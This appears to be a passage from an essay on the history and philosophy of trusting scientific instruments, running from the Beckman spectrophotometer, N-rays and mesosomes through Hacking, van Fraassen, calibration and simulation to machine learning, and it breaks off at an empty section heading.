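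In July 1941 Arnold Beckman's company in California introduced the DU spectrophotometer, which combined a hydrogen lamp, a light-sensitive tube and a prism made of quartz, because ordinary glass absorbs much of the ultraviolet. The analyst chose a wavelength, closed a shutter to set the zero, put plain solvent in the beam to set the dial to 100 per cent, then swapped in the sample and read the result. She no longer needed to know how to handle photographic plates or align a prism. *Evolution of UV-Vis spectrophotometers*, in the trade magazine Lab Manager, claims that the DU cut the time for an analysis from hours or even weeks to minutes. According to the Beckman Foundation, the first published study to use a DU, in 1942, measured vitamin A in food supplements for troops.

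The analyst still needed to know how absorption relates to concentration:

A = log₁₀(I₀/I) = ecl.

Here A is the absorbance, I₀ is the light that passes through the solvent, I is the light that passes through the sample, c is the concentration, l is the distance the light travels through the liquid, and e is a constant for each substance and wavelength. If a sample of vitamin A in a cell one centimetre wide lets through 25 per cent of the light, A is log₁₀ 4, or 0.602. The constant for vitamin A is about 1,830 when c is in grams per 100 millilitres, so the concentration is 0.602/1,830 grams per 100 millilitres, or about 3.3 micrograms per millilitre.

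This calculation assumes that nothing else in the sample absorbs at 325 nanometres. Fish oils contain other substances that do, so even a DU in perfect order would give too high a figure for the vitamin. In 1946 the British chemists Richard Morton and A. L. Stubbs published a correction based on readings at three wavelengths. An analyst didn't need to understand phototubes to apply it, but did need to know what else the oil might contain.

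Some errors came from inside the instrument, where a little light of other wavelengths always scatters onto the detector. A sample that lets through 0.1 per cent of the chosen light should give an absorbance of 3, but if stray light adds another 0.1 per cent, the reading is 2.7, and even a completely opaque sample gives a reading of only 3. The manufacturer's engineers understood such limits and could tell the user which readings to distrust. The company also replaced one early model, whose wavelength scale was too cramped in the ultraviolet, with another that was easier to read.

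### Baird on knowledge in things

The philosopher Davis Baird argues that instruments like these contain knowledge. His main example is the direct-reading spectrometer, which measures the light that hot metal gives off and shows the percentage of each element on a dial. *Encapsulating Knowledge* (Baird, 1998) explains that the Dow Chemical Company needed a fast way to measure calcium in the magnesium alloy it made for aircraft. With too little calcium the metal would not roll properly, and with too much it burned during welding. Chemical analysis took days and photographic analysis took hours, so the metal had been poured before the results were ready. Jason Saunderson and his colleagues at Dow replaced the photographic film with photomultiplier tubes, which turn faint light into an electric current. They began in January 1944 and had a working instrument by September. Within a month of its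 installation at the foundry, it was analysing 4,000 samples a month, each in a matter of minutes.

Baird describes the change as a transfer of skill from the analyst to the instrument. Analysts needed less skill because the instrument's parts now did the work they had done by reading photographs. In 1947 Dow licensed the design to Baird's father's company, Baird Associates, so Baird writes with access to private papers and perhaps some affection for the machine.

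Baird's book *Thing Knowledge* (2004) makes the general claim that instruments are forms of scientific knowledge in their own right, and not just aids to theory (summarised in Clark University's *Thing Knowledge*, 2026). His earlier article, *Thing Knowledge* (2002), argues that reliable function takes the place of truth when the knowledge is in a device. People can use a true sentence far from where it was discovered and depend on it for a long time, and the same is true of a device that reliably performs a function. By "function" Baird means something close to the mathematical sense, a dependable pairing of inputs with outputs. Thomas Davenport, a Vermont blacksmith with no training in electromagnetism, patented an electric motor in 1837 that could power a printing press. Baird holds that the motor contained knowledge that Davenport could not have put into words.

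The Dow spectrometer also shows that a well-understood product can include an effect its maker cannot explain. Buyers could not explain how the instrument sensed light, and its designer, Saunderson, did not know why the output of the photomultiplier tubes varied greatly with exactly where the light struck them. He put a plate of ground quartz in front of each tube to spread the light over the sensitive surface, and the averaged output was steady enough to use.

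Baird acknowledges an awkward consequence of his view. If reliable performance is enough for knowledge, then a spider's web contains knowledge of catching insects, and the solar system may contain knowledge of gravity. He leans towards requiring that a person made the device, but not that the maker understood it, though he does not find this fully satisfactory. His view also leaves a practical gap, because a working motor may embody what Davenport knew without helping its owner recognise conditions that will stop it or work out why it has stopped.

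### Latour on how a device becomes settled

Bruno Latour, a French sociologist of science, was interested in why people stop asking what is inside a black box. *Opening Pandora's Black Box*, the introduction to his book *Science in Action* (Latour, 1987), takes the term "black box" from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Cyberneticians draw a box in place of any machinery that is too complex to spell out. Latour describes a researcher, John Whittaker, who uses an Eclipse computer to display the structure of DNA. People had fought over the double helix and the computer's design a few years or decades earlier, but Whittaker does not reconsider either and is concerned only with their input and output.

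According to Latour, a device or claim becomes a black box through how other people use it. Each scientist who uses a result without questioning it gives the next one more reason to do the same, because anyone who objects must then challenge all the work that depends on it. Laboratories, companies and training courses also help keep the box closed, so that reopening it becomes harder and harder, though still possible.

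This account describes how the Beckman DU spread, and how nuclear magnetic resonance spectrometers later became standard equipment for chemists. It does not distinguish black boxes that scientists can justifiably leave unexamined from those they cannot. A result can still be an artefact after scientists have used it for years, trained students on it and built further work on it.

### N-rays

In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected French physicist in Nancy, was experimenting with X-rays when he thought he had found a new kind of ray that passed through aluminium. He named it the N-ray after his city. The rays supposedly made a small spark or a glowing phosphorescent surface slightly brighter, and Blondlot detected them by watching for this change in a dark room. He and others soon reported the rays from many sources, including bricks that had lain in the sun and wood under pressure.

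The eye is a poor instrument for judging changes in a faint light, which seems to brighten and fade as the eye adapts to the dark or shifts its gaze. The observer usually knew when and where the brightening should occur, so he could easily count a random flicker as a success. Many physicists elsewhere, including Heinrich Rubens and Otto Lummer in Germany, saw nothing, but supporters could reply that these physicists had not trained their eyes.

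The American physicist Robert W. Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in September 1904. He could not see a spark change in brightness when N-rays fell on it, and his hosts told him his eyes were not sensitive enough. He therefore tried a test that did not depend on his eyesight. He asked them to say when he was blocking the rays with his hand, and they could not do so correctly, according to The Skeptic's *The Blondlot Bombshell*.

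Blondlot then showed Wood how an aluminium prism spread N-rays into a spectrum. According to Wood's letter about the visit, reproduced in Kook Science's *N ray*, the rays came through a slit about 3 millimetres wide, and the observer moved a line of phosphorescent paint about half a millimetre wide to find where it grew brighter. Wood was surprised to hear that a 3-millimetre beam could produce separate bright places less than a tenth of a millimetre apart. In the dark, he quietly removed the prism and asked for the measurement again. Blondlot reported the same pattern as before, according to the American Physical Society's *September 1904*.

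If the prism had been bending the rays, removing it would have moved or destroyed the pattern. Wood could see this without a theory of N-rays, because he only needed to know what the prism was supposed to do.

Blondlot's evidence also included photographs (MIT Libraries, 2011). To make them, he exposed a plate to a spark many times, moving it by hand between exposures with the rays and exposures without them. Wood suspected that the person moving the plate, who knew which image should come out brighter, unconsciously gave that image slightly longer exposures. The plate recorded the light accurately, but the person's expectation may have affected how much light reached it. Wood suggested that Rubens and Lummer repeat the experiment with Blondlot's group to find the error.

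### Mesosomes

Electron microscopists in the 1950s saw bag-like folds of membrane inside certain bacteria. They called the folds mesosomes and suggested that these helped the cell divide. An electron microscope works in a vacuum and its beam can pass through only very thin specimens, so microscopists could not look at living bacteria. They hardened the cells with a chemical fixative such as osmium tetroxide, replaced the water with resin, cut thin slices and stained them with heavy metals.

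Mesosomes were clear and easy to find. The artist Ellen Levy worked in microbiology while they were still widely accepted, and in *Two artists combine art, science and skepticism* she recalls that "people could get the same results over and over again". Different laboratories with different microscopes agreed because they prepared their bacteria in similar ways. Their agreement ruled out a defect in any one microscope, but the fixative could still have produced the mesosomes.

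Freezing gave microscopists another way to prepare the cells. In freeze-etching, they freeze the bacteria, crack them open in a vacuum, let some of the ice evaporate and make a metal copy of the exposed surface. This seemed at first to confirm the mesosome, which Nanne Nanninga described in freeze-etched *Bacillus subtilis* in 1968. In 1971 he published a comparison of chemical and physical fixation in the same species, and in the following years Michael Higgins and Lolita Daneo-Moore compared fixed and unfixed cells of another bacterium. Microscopists found few mesosomes in cells frozen without fixative, and many more when they added fixative first. In the early 1980s Jacques Dubochet and colleagues froze bacteria so fast that the water turned to glass instead of ice crystals, and saw no mesosomes in them.

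In the comparisons, mesosomes appeared in cells that were chemically fixed before freezing, which made it harder to argue that freezing destroys them. The fixative might still have protected real mesosomes from the ice, but very fast freezing weakened that suggestion, because it does less damage and stops the cell before its membrane has time to rearrange. A chemical fixative takes longer to spread through the cell and can disturb the membrane on the way. By the early 1980s most microbiologists had concluded that the fixative produced the folds.

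Philosophers disagree about how the microscopists reached this conclusion. Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that the case counts against robustness, the philosophers' term for convergence. He held that the microscopists did not use it as their criterion for whether mesosomes were real, and would not have been justified in doing so. Culp replied in *Defending Robustness* (1994) that a fuller reading of the research shows the opposite. She argued that the more robust body of data eventually counted against the mesosome, and that microscopists were right to rely on it.

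Robert Hudson rejected both positions. In *Mesosomes* (1999), he argued that the microbiologists used what he calls reliable process reasoning. They first gave grounds for thinking that a way of preparing cells was reliable, and then accepted what it showed. Hudson also disputed Rasmussen's later, broader claim that the microbiologists had no constant method and that experimental work generally changes its methods as it goes.

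The early freezing results favour Hudson over a simple version of Culp's view. In 1968, anyone who merely counted methods would have found that chemical fixation and freeze-etching agreed, and would have become more confident in a structure that was not there. The later results fit Culp better, since several methods that avoided the fixative agreed. But to know that these were the methods to count, microbiologists had to know that the earlier ones shared a harmful step, which is knowledge about how the process works. Hudson's account is also incomplete, because the grounds for calling a procedure reliable may include its agreement with other procedures. Harry Collins and Allan Franklin disagreed over a similar problem about calibration.

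### Who could open the box

A telegraph operator whose coherer stopped responding could tap it, turn it or fit another tube. If that failed, he had nobody to ask, because Branly and Lodge disagreed about what happened between the metal filings inside it. Marconi dealt with the coherer's limits by replacing it with a detector that worked on a different principle. Doctors with a faulty X-ray tube before 1912 were better off, because glassblowers and physicists knew how to make the tube even though they did not know what X-rays were.

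The owner of a Beckman DU could call the company, where somebody knew what each part did, had drawings of it and could test the lamp, the prism and the phototube separately. The maker's knowledge can have gaps, as Saunderson's quartz plate shows, but Saunderson had at least found the faulty part and measured what it did.

This kind of help would not have exposed N-rays or mesosomes. An engineer who took an electron microscope apart would have found nothing wrong with it, because the folds were already in the bacteria when they were put in the microscope. Wood and the microbiologists found the errors by changing one step and checking whether the result changed. They could do this because the procedures had separate steps with known purposes, so someone who doubted a result could remove the prism or leave out the fixative and know what should happen.

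## Philosophers on why instruments deserve trust, 1981 to 2018

Wood discredited N-rays by secretly removing a prism, and microbiologists gave up the mesosome after comparing cells prepared in different ways. In the 1980s philosophers began to ask why such checks justify trusting an instrument. Much of the debate started from Bas van Fraassen's book *The Scientific Image* (1980), which defended constructive empiricism. On this view, a person who accepts a scientific theory needs to believe only what it implies about things that people can perceive without instruments. She can use the rest of the theory without deciding whether it is true. Van Fraassen counted Jupiter's moons as perceptible because an astronaut could travel there and see them, but he did not count blood platelets, which are too small to see without a microscope at any distance.

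### Hacking on needles, platelets and grids

In *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, Hacking developed a reply he had first published in 1981. He argued that people learn to see with a microscope by working on specimens, not just by looking at them. A biologist who injects fluid into a cell sees the glass needle jerk through the cell wall and the fluid ooze from its tip as she turns a screw on a full-sized plunger. She decides when and where the change happens, and a flaw in the lens would not produce changes that matched her movements.

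Hacking denied that this confidence comes from theory. He thought people need optics to design a microscope but not to use one, and hardly any biologists know enough optics to satisfy a physicist. One of his examples is the field emission microscope, which gave pictures of large molecules. Its users first thought the pictures were something like shadows and later learned that diffraction produced them, but they trusted the pictures throughout. Abbe's work is a difficulty for Hacking because the false lines Abbe explained look as sharp as real ones, and practice alone had not taught microscopists to recognise them.

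Hacking's argument from coincidence comes from his first experience in a laboratory. Under a low-power electron microscope, blood platelets show small dots known as dense bodies. His mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that the microscope itself was producing them. He compared electron microscope pictures of platelet slices with pictures from a fluorescence microscope, which records light from a dye in the specimen. The slices lay on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square, so he could find the same piece of the same cell in both pictures. The dots were in the same places, and within five minutes he knew he had been wrong. Electron transmission and fluorescence have almost nothing in common, and Hacking thought it would be a preposterous coincidence if both kept producing the same false pattern.

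The result rules out an artifact of either microscope, but it doesn't rule out one in the slices themselves. Damage from cutting the tissue could have appeared in both pictures, just as the effect of a fixative appeared in mesosome pictures from many laboratories.

Hacking also argued from how the grid is made. Its makers draw a large grid in ink, shrink it photographically and deposit metal on the result, producing a disc barely visible to the naked eye. Almost any kind of microscope then shows the squares and letters they drew. Hacking thought no one could seriously doubt that the disc has this structure, because people had made it that way by a process they understood.

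### Van Fraassen's reply

Van Fraassen answered in 1985 that Hacking had assumed the shrinking process works. Part of the evidence that it preserves the pattern comes from viewing the finished discs through microscopes, so the argument relies on what it is meant to prove. Duncan and Lugg (1988), in *Critical Notice*, found this objection hard to fault. They also agreed with him that the argument's scope is limited, because an electron is nothing like a grid that someone can hold with tweezers. Van Fraassen also suggested that people may have adjusted one kind of microscope until it agreed with another, in which case the microscopes' agreement about the dense bodies is no coincidence.

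A defender of Hacking can partly answer both objections. She can test the shrinking process by starting with a grid large enough to see, halving it, comparing the copies by eye, and repeating this until the squares are too small to see. Beyond that point she assumes that the process keeps working the same way, but she has not relied on a microscope. Makers may have adjusted both microscopes using other specimens, but that would not put dots in matching places on a new one. Skaer also expected the pictures to differ, so he had no wish to make them agree.

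In *Constructive Empiricism Now*, van Fraassen (2001) proposed thinking of instruments as ways of creating new things to see, rather than as windows onto a hidden world. He compared microscope images to rainbows. Two people standing apart see a rainbow in different places, so there is no coloured arch in the sky, yet cameras record it and it always appears at an angle of 42 degrees. He called such things "public hallucinations". Some of them, such as a tree's reflection in water, are pictures of real objects. People know the reflection is a picture of the tree because they can also look at the tree and study how its position relates to the reflection and to their own. They cannot do the same for a single-celled paramecium under a microscope, so they have to assume it is related to the image in the right way.

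Van Fraassen wanted to show that a person may reasonably withhold belief, not that belief is irrational. He added that he would not much mind if readers rejected his view for light microscopes, as long as they accepted it for electron microscopes. His position is also compatible with much scientific practice. He can rely on an electron microscope to predict what a fluorescence microscope will show, because people can see both pictures without further instruments. But Skaer wanted to know whether the dots came from the electron beam or from the platelet. Both possible causes are too small or too faint to perceive, so distinguishing perceptible from imperceptible things does not help to identify the right one. Duncan and Lugg see no conflict, because van Fraassen can let microscopists sort real structures from artefacts and still ask whether anyone ought to believe in the structures.

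### How much agreement is worth

A calculation makes the argument from coincidence more exact. Suppose a microscopist gives a structure a probability of 0.1 of being real before she looks. Her microscope shows a real structure 90 per cent of the time (its hit rate) and shows a structure that is not there 10 per cent of the time (its false-alarm rate). After one positive result, Bayes's theorem gives the probability that the structure is real:

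P(real | one positive) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.09/0.18 = 0.5.

Now she tries a second microscope with the same hit and false-alarm rates, whose errors are independent of the first one's. If it also gives a positive result, then

P(real | two positives) = (0.1 × 0.9²) / (0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1²) = 0.081/0.090 = 0.9.

If the second microscope instead shares all the errors of the first, it gives a positive result whenever the first one does. The second result therefore leaves the probability at 0.5.

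Many pairs of instruments fall between these extremes. Suppose the second microscope repeats the first one's result, right or wrong, in some share of cases and works independently in the rest.

| Share of cases in which the second repeats the first | Probability after two positives |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

If the second microscope simply repeats the first one's result in a tenth of cases, the chance that both show a structure that isn't there nearly doubles, from 1 in 100 to 1.9 in 100. Van Fraassen's suspicion about adjusted microscopes implies that the second may repeat the first in nearly all cases.

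The calculation cannot give the share. Hacking listed polarising, phase-contrast and interference microscopes, among others, and argued that they use essentially unrelated properties of light. But they all lose the light that misses the lens, so they have a common source of error for detail near Abbe's limit, though not for an object many wavelengths wide. A microscopist needs some knowledge of how the instruments work to tell which case applies.

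How much a disagreement between instruments matters also depends on what each one can detect. The probability falls back to 0.1 when the second microscope shows nothing, but only if that microscope would have shown a real structure nine times out of ten. Hacking mentions that dense bodies do not appear under every technique. Their absence is evidence against them only where the technique should have revealed them.

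### Overlap and what lies beyond it

Users of the first instrument of its kind have no other instrument to check it against. Humphreys (2004) discussed the argument that people have a reason to trust such an instrument on things only it can detect if it agrees with their unaided senses wherever they can use both. Galileo's tests on earthly objects relied on this reasoning. Hacking quotes a biology textbook by E. M. Slayter that applies it to the microscope. At low power, a familiar object looks slightly larger but otherwise the same, so when a higher power reveals new detail, it is natural to assume that the detail also belongs to the object.

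People sometimes trust an instrument over their senses even when both can detect the same thing. Lukewarm water feels hot to a hand that has just come out of cold water, and most people then believe the thermometer. People can therefore start by checking an instrument against the senses without treating the senses as the final authority, which fits Chang's account of how later standards correct earlier ones.

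Trust is harder to justify beyond the overlap, since many rules can agree inside the range people have checked and diverge outside it, as the readings of mercury and air thermometers did in Regnault's tests. One remedy is to build a chain of overlaps, in which each new instrument agrees with the previous one over part of its range. Suppose an observer makes a series of lenses, each twice as strong as the last, and checks the scale of each against the one before to within 2 per cent. Ten steps multiply the magnification by 1,024. If every check is wrong by 2 per cent in the same direction, the final scale is wrong by 22 per cent (1.02¹⁰ = 1.22). If the errors are random, they partly cancel and the total is typically about 6 per cent.

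A chain like this controls errors that build up gradually. It protects less against an effect that hardly matters at one size and dominates at another, as diffraction does when details approach half a wavelength. A user with a theory of the instrument can predict where such an effect begins. Without one, she has to assume that nothing new happens between the last thing she checked and the one she wants to study.

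### The experimenter's regress

Nobody can feel a gravitational wave, so the range of a gravitational-wave detector has no overlap with that of the senses. Einstein's theory of gravity predicts these waves, which very slightly stretch and squeeze whatever they pass through. In 1969 Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, announced that he had detected them with aluminium bars weighing more than a tonne. Crystals on each bar turned its vibrations into a voltage. Traffic, earth tremors and the heat of the metal also make a bar vibrate, so Weber looked for simultaneous pulses from bars in Maryland and near Chicago, about 1,000 kilometres away.

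Some pulses will coincide by chance. If each bar registers 100 random pulses a day and the experimenter counts any two within half a second of each other as a coincidence, one will occur about every nine days. Weber reported more coincidences than chance would explain. Other groups built similar detectors and did not find the excess.

The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed the physicists involved and, in *Changing Order* (1985), described a general problem he called the experimenter's regress. To know whether a detector is good, physicists have to know whether it gives the right result. The right result depends on whether detectable waves reach the Earth, and to find that out they need a good detector. Weber could say that the other groups had built poor detectors, and they could say the same about his. Collins argued that physicists cannot break this circle by experiment alone and end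 up agreeing for other reasons, such as who has the better reputation or argues more persuasively. Boyd, in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics*, restates the problem as whether anything other than an instrument's success can show that it is working.

Allan Franklin, a physicist who turned to the history and philosophy of experiment, answered that physicists can test a detector without knowing whether the signal they are looking for exists, by using a substitute for it. Weber's critics sent pulses of known energy into their bars and found the pulses in the data. Their method of analysis picked out the pulses better than Weber's did.

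Collins objected that the test assumes the substitute affects the detector in the same way as the unknown signal. Weber made a similar point. He accepted that his method was worse at finding the short test pulses but argued that real waves might have a different shape. The critics then analysed their own data by his method too and still found nothing. In *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Franklin concedes that the case is not typical, because the substitute signal in most experiments is much less open to doubt. He also sees no support for the regress in another of Collins's cases, in which researchers tried to copy a new type of laser, because Collins himself wrote that nobody there had doubted whether a given laser was working.

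The physicists had other evidence against Weber. He reported that pulses in his detector coincided with pulses in a detector run by David Douglass at Rochester, but the two laboratories had recorded the time differently, and the pulses he had matched were about four hours apart. His procedure had found coincidences that no wave could have caused. Like Wood when he removed the prism, the critics only needed to know when the effect should disappear. Douglass also found an error in Weber's computer program that had produced false coincidences. Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (2017) dates the rejection of Weber's claim to around 1975, although he defended it until his death in 2000.

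Franklin's account fits this evidence better than Collins's, but Collins was right that the test pulses could not settle the question by themselves, because physicists had to judge how closely the pulses resembled a wave that nobody had yet detected. Boyd accepts that every calibration relies on earlier procedures, and that in practice experimenters end the chain by adopting assumptions they may revise in light of later results. In *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, Perovic (2017) argues that Franklin distinguished too sharply between calibrating and measuring. Physicists at this proton collider do both at once, using closely connected procedures. Perovic denies that this brings back the regress, which he thinks relies on an oversimplified picture of how calibration and measurement are related.

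### Black-box and white-box calibration

Weber's critics fed in a known pulse and looked at what came out. In 2017, the philosopher Eran Tal called this general approach black-box calibration. The user records the instrument's output for a series of known inputs and draws a curve through the points. She then uses the curve to turn later outputs into measurements, without needing to describe the inside of the instrument.

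In white-box calibration, people divide the instrument into parts or steps and model each one separately. They estimate how much each step shifts the final reading, correct for it, and work out how uncertain the correction is. If the uncertainties are u₁, u₂ and so on, and are independent of each other, the total is

u = √(u₁² + u₂² + …).

The most accurate clocks need this approach, because no better clock exists to supply the known inputs. An atomic clock in Boulder, Colorado, stands about 1,650 metres above sea level, and relativity implies that it runs faster there than it would at sea level. The fractional difference is

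gh/c² = (9.8 × 1,650) / (3.0 × 10⁸)² ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹³,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, h is the height and c is the speed of light. This comes to about 16 billionths of a second a day. The clock's operators calculate the correction from its height, and make others for effects such as the warmth of its surroundings.

A white-box model can cover conditions that nobody has tried, and it helps people decide which part to examine when a reading is wrong. But if the model omits a step or relies on a false theory, both the correction and the stated uncertainty will be wrong. *Perspectival Instruments* (Creţu 2022) discusses a related worry, that the theory of an instrument and the theory of what it measures may support each other circularly. For example, physicists using the Boulder clock to test relativity would have to leave out the height correction or check it independently.

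Black-box calibration needs less theory, but it still needs some. Tal holds that all calibration involves modelling, and even someone who only matches inputs to outputs has to assume that the instrument will respond in use as it did during the test.

### Simulations as instruments

Humphreys compared computational methods with instruments, which raised the question of whether a computer program can be trusted on the same grounds. Light travels from Jupiter through a telescope to the eye, but nothing has to pass from a star to the computer that simulates it. The program works from equations and numbers that people have put in, so it can calculate correctly from a false theory, a problem with no exact counterpart in a telescope.

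Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss argued in 2009 that simulation raises few, if any, new philosophical problems, and that most questions about it are versions of older ones about models, experiments and thought experiments. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) quotes their denial that simulation is a "revolutionary departure from everything that philosophers were worried about in the past".

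Humphreys replied in the same year with four issues that he considered new, including epistemic opacity. He compared a simulation with a mathematical proof. A mathematician can go through a proof and decide which steps matter and whether each is justified, but no one can do this for every step of a large computation. Frigg and Reiss could answer that people had trusted instruments for centuries without following every step inside them. In a passage from his 2004 book that Durán quotes, Humphreys had already traced the problem to the need for speed and concluded that "we must abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency for computational science". Whether or not this problem is new, anyone justifying a simulation's result needs grounds other than a check of every step.

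### Computational reliabilism

In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed grounds of this kind under the name computational reliabilism. On their account, which applies reliabilism to computer simulations, a person is justified in believing a result if she believes it because a reliable computational process produced it. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) point out in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that the account requires more than ordinary reliabilism does, because the person must also give reasons for thinking that the program she uses is reliable.

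Durán and Formanek named four sources of such reasons. The first is verification and validation. Verification means checking that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation means checking that the equations fit the world. For example, a simple program might calculate a quantity that starts at 1 and shrinks at a rate equal to its own size. The exact value after one unit of time is 0.3679. The program gives 0.3487 if it divides the time into 10 steps, 0.3585 with 20 steps, and 0.3660 with 100. The results approach the exact answer, so the program passes this verification test. Validation would require measurements to check whether a real substance decays at that rate.

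Another source is robustness analysis, which means testing whether a result survives changes to the model or its assumptions. It is the equivalent of convergence for simulations and has the same limit. Two simulations built on the same mistaken equation can agree perfectly, but their agreement is no better evidence than agreement between two microscopes that share the same errors.

A history of successful and unsuccessful uses also counts, as does the knowledge of experts. A good history supports only uses that resemble the earlier ones. Durán describes how the European rocket Ariane 5 failed about 37 seconds into its first flight in 1996. Its guidance software included a module that had worked on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 flew differently, and its horizontal velocity gave a number above 32,767, the maximum for the 16-bit format into which the module converted it. Durán notes that formal verification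 of the module would have detected this fault, which its successful use on Ariane 4 had not revealed. Humphreys objected to relying on success rates for a different reason, that a few very serious errors may matter more than a high average.

These sources suit opaque systems because they depend very little on what happens inside the program. The account still relies on some knowledge of how the program works, which experts contribute. Durán later extended the account to some forms of machine learning.

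Schmidt and Blatt object that the computer is only part of the process that leads to a belief. They describe a rescue robot whose screen labels an object "door, 100%". A novice may take the label as certain, while someone who knows the system's limitations will be more careful. The same output can therefore lead to a reliable belief in one person and an unreliable one in another. Similarly, a chemist needed to know about fish oils before she could rely on a Beckman spectrophotometer.

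Schmidt and Blatt also object that the account leaves open how often a process has to be right to count as reliable. They argue that this depends on how much harm an error would do. A detector that is wrong one time in a hundred might be good enough for choosing which room to search first, but not for telling a police officer that a building contains no bomb. Most users can't test a system well enough to judge this, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it.

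## Machine learning compared with instruments, 2019 to 2022

As physicists and biologists came to rely on neural networks, philosophers asked whether these models can be trusted on the same grounds as instruments. Mitchell (2019), in *Instrumental Perspectivism*, argued that they can, but Duede (2022) disagreed. Both allow that scientists can be justified in relying on learned models, but they differ on what the justification is.

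### How NMR yields a protein structure

Mitchell compares machine learning with nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy. She names NMR and X-ray crystallography as the two main experimental methods for finding a protein's structure. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines which other molecules it can bind. Atoms are too small to see, so nobody can check an NMR structure by looking at the protein.

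The experimenter dissolves the protein and puts the solution in a strong magnetic field. The nuclei of its hydrogen atoms behave like tiny magnets and tend to line up with the field. A short pulse of radio waves knocks them out of line, and as they return they give off radio waves with a frequency of

ν = γB/2π,

where B is the strength of the field and γ is a constant for each kind of nucleus. For hydrogen, γ/2π is about 42.6 megahertz per tesla, so in a field of 14.1 tesla the nuclei give off waves at about 600 megahertz.

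The electrons around each nucleus shield it slightly from the field, which changes its frequency by a few parts per million. One part per million is 600 hertz here, which the instrument can easily measure. These differences let the experimenter tell one hydrogen atom from another. Because she also knows the order of the amino acids in the chain, she can work out which signal comes from which amino acid.

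Excited nuclei also pass some of their magnetisation to their neighbours, and the strength of this transfer falls with the sixth power of the distance. If two hydrogen atoms a known distance r₀ apart give a signal of strength S₀, then two others that give a signal of strength S are at a distance of about

r = r₀ (S₀/S)^(1/6).

For example, if r₀ is 0.18 nanometres and the second signal is a hundredth as strong as the first, the second pair is about 0.39 nanometres apart. Misjudging the signal's strength by a factor of two would change this distance by only 12 per cent. A computer then searches for ways of folding the chain that fit hundreds of such distances and the rules of chemistry, such as the rule that two atoms cannot occupy the same place.

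### How NMR earned trust

An attempt to detect nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) in lithium compounds in 1936 gave no measurable signal. A 1941 report described signals from the hydrogen in water, but the results did not replicate reliably. Felix Bloch's laboratory at Stanford and Edward Purcell's at Harvard both detected the effect in 1946. Mitchell dates the first NMR spectrum of a protein, the enzyme ribonuclease, to 1957. In 1964 Richard Ernst introduced short, intense pulses that excite all the nuclei at once, which made the instrument much more sensitive.

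In her account, the turning point was a lecture that Kurt Wüthrich published in 1970. It showed that NMR studies of proteins in solution could yield structures similar to those from X-ray studies of crystals. A more demanding comparison came in 1986, after Wüthrich's group had begun to work out complete structures. His group and Robert Huber's X-ray group independently determined the structure of the small protein tendamistat, and their results agreed closely.

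Mitchell finds two grounds for trusting NMR in this history. One is the theory of the instrument, which covers how magnetic fields and radio pulses affect nuclei, and how the sample's preparation and surroundings might disturb the result. This theory does not imply where the atoms of any particular protein are, so it does not bias the instrument towards one proposed structure over another. Chang advised experimenters to make as few assumptions as possible, but Mitchell thinks it matters more which assumptions they make.

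Eventually there is no smaller step for a theory to explain, and the case then depends on her second ground, the stability of the results. If repeating an experiment with the same procedure gives the same result, a random disturbance probably did not produce that result. Agreement between NMR and crystallography is stronger evidence, because the two methods have different sources of error.

### From the instrument to the learning rule

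Mitchell applies both grounds to machine learning. The input data correspond to the thing observed, and the pattern or prediction corresponds to the measurement. Instead of a theory of the instrument, scientists need an analysis of the learning rule, which would explain why a certain kind of learning or data representation suits a certain kind of problem.

For stability, she cites a 2018 article in *Science* about a "replication crisis" in artificial intelligence. Researchers who wanted to compare a new algorithm with an established benchmark could not reproduce the benchmark's results. She takes their alarm as a sign that the field already accepts the standards that apply to instruments. Their alarm does suggest that researchers want their results to replicate, but if a second team repeats the training and gets the same score, that shows only that the procedure is repeatable. Microscopists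 could also repeat the procedure that produced mesosomes.

Convergence is also harder to achieve with a learned model. AlphaFold2 learned from measured structures, most of them obtained by crystallography. A correct prediction of a new crystal structure is therefore good evidence that it can predict what crystallographers will find, but weaker evidence about the protein's shape in a living cell, because the network may have learned any distortion that crystals commonly cause. Wüthrich's NMR measurements did not depend on crystals in this way.

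Her first ground raises a further problem, because a theory of the learning rule doesn't explain what the network has learned. In the earlier example with one parameter, the learning rule moved w towards 3. If someone had mistakenly recorded the right answer as 8 instead of 6, the same rule would have moved w towards 4. A person could understand the rule perfectly and still not know which function was correct. The theory of NMR, in contrast, relates the strength of a signal to the distance between two atoms. A theory of the learning rule is more like an account of how Galileo ground his lenses, which would explain how he made a telescope but not how it magnifies.

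In the same year, Boge and Grünke, in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which bears on this. Averaged over every way the data could have arisen, all classification methods have the same error rate on new cases. A method can therefore do better than others only on problems that suit it. Mitchell allows for this by asking which rules suit which problems, but the answer has to come partly from knowledge of the problem.

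Boge and Grünke also distinguish how a network learns from what it learns. They describe experiments by Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby, who trained small networks to sort 4,096 patterns of points on a sphere into two classes. At first, the networks' layers gained information about the right answers. In a second, much longer phase, they lost unneeded information about the input. Other researchers later reported that some common types of network do not show the second phase. Findings like these help explain the learning process, but they do not identify the features a network uses to classify a pattern.

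Statistics offers some assurance without any theory of the learning rule. Suppose that a network's outputs are either right or wrong, and someone tests it on n cases drawn at random from a population. The chance that the error rate in the test differs from the rate in the population by at least ε is no more than

2e^(−2nε²).

With 10,000 test cases drawn at random from a population, the chance that a function's accuracy on the test differs from its accuracy on the whole population by two percentage points or more is below 0.1 per cent. This holds for any function, however opaque, but only for its average performance on that population.

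### Duede on track records

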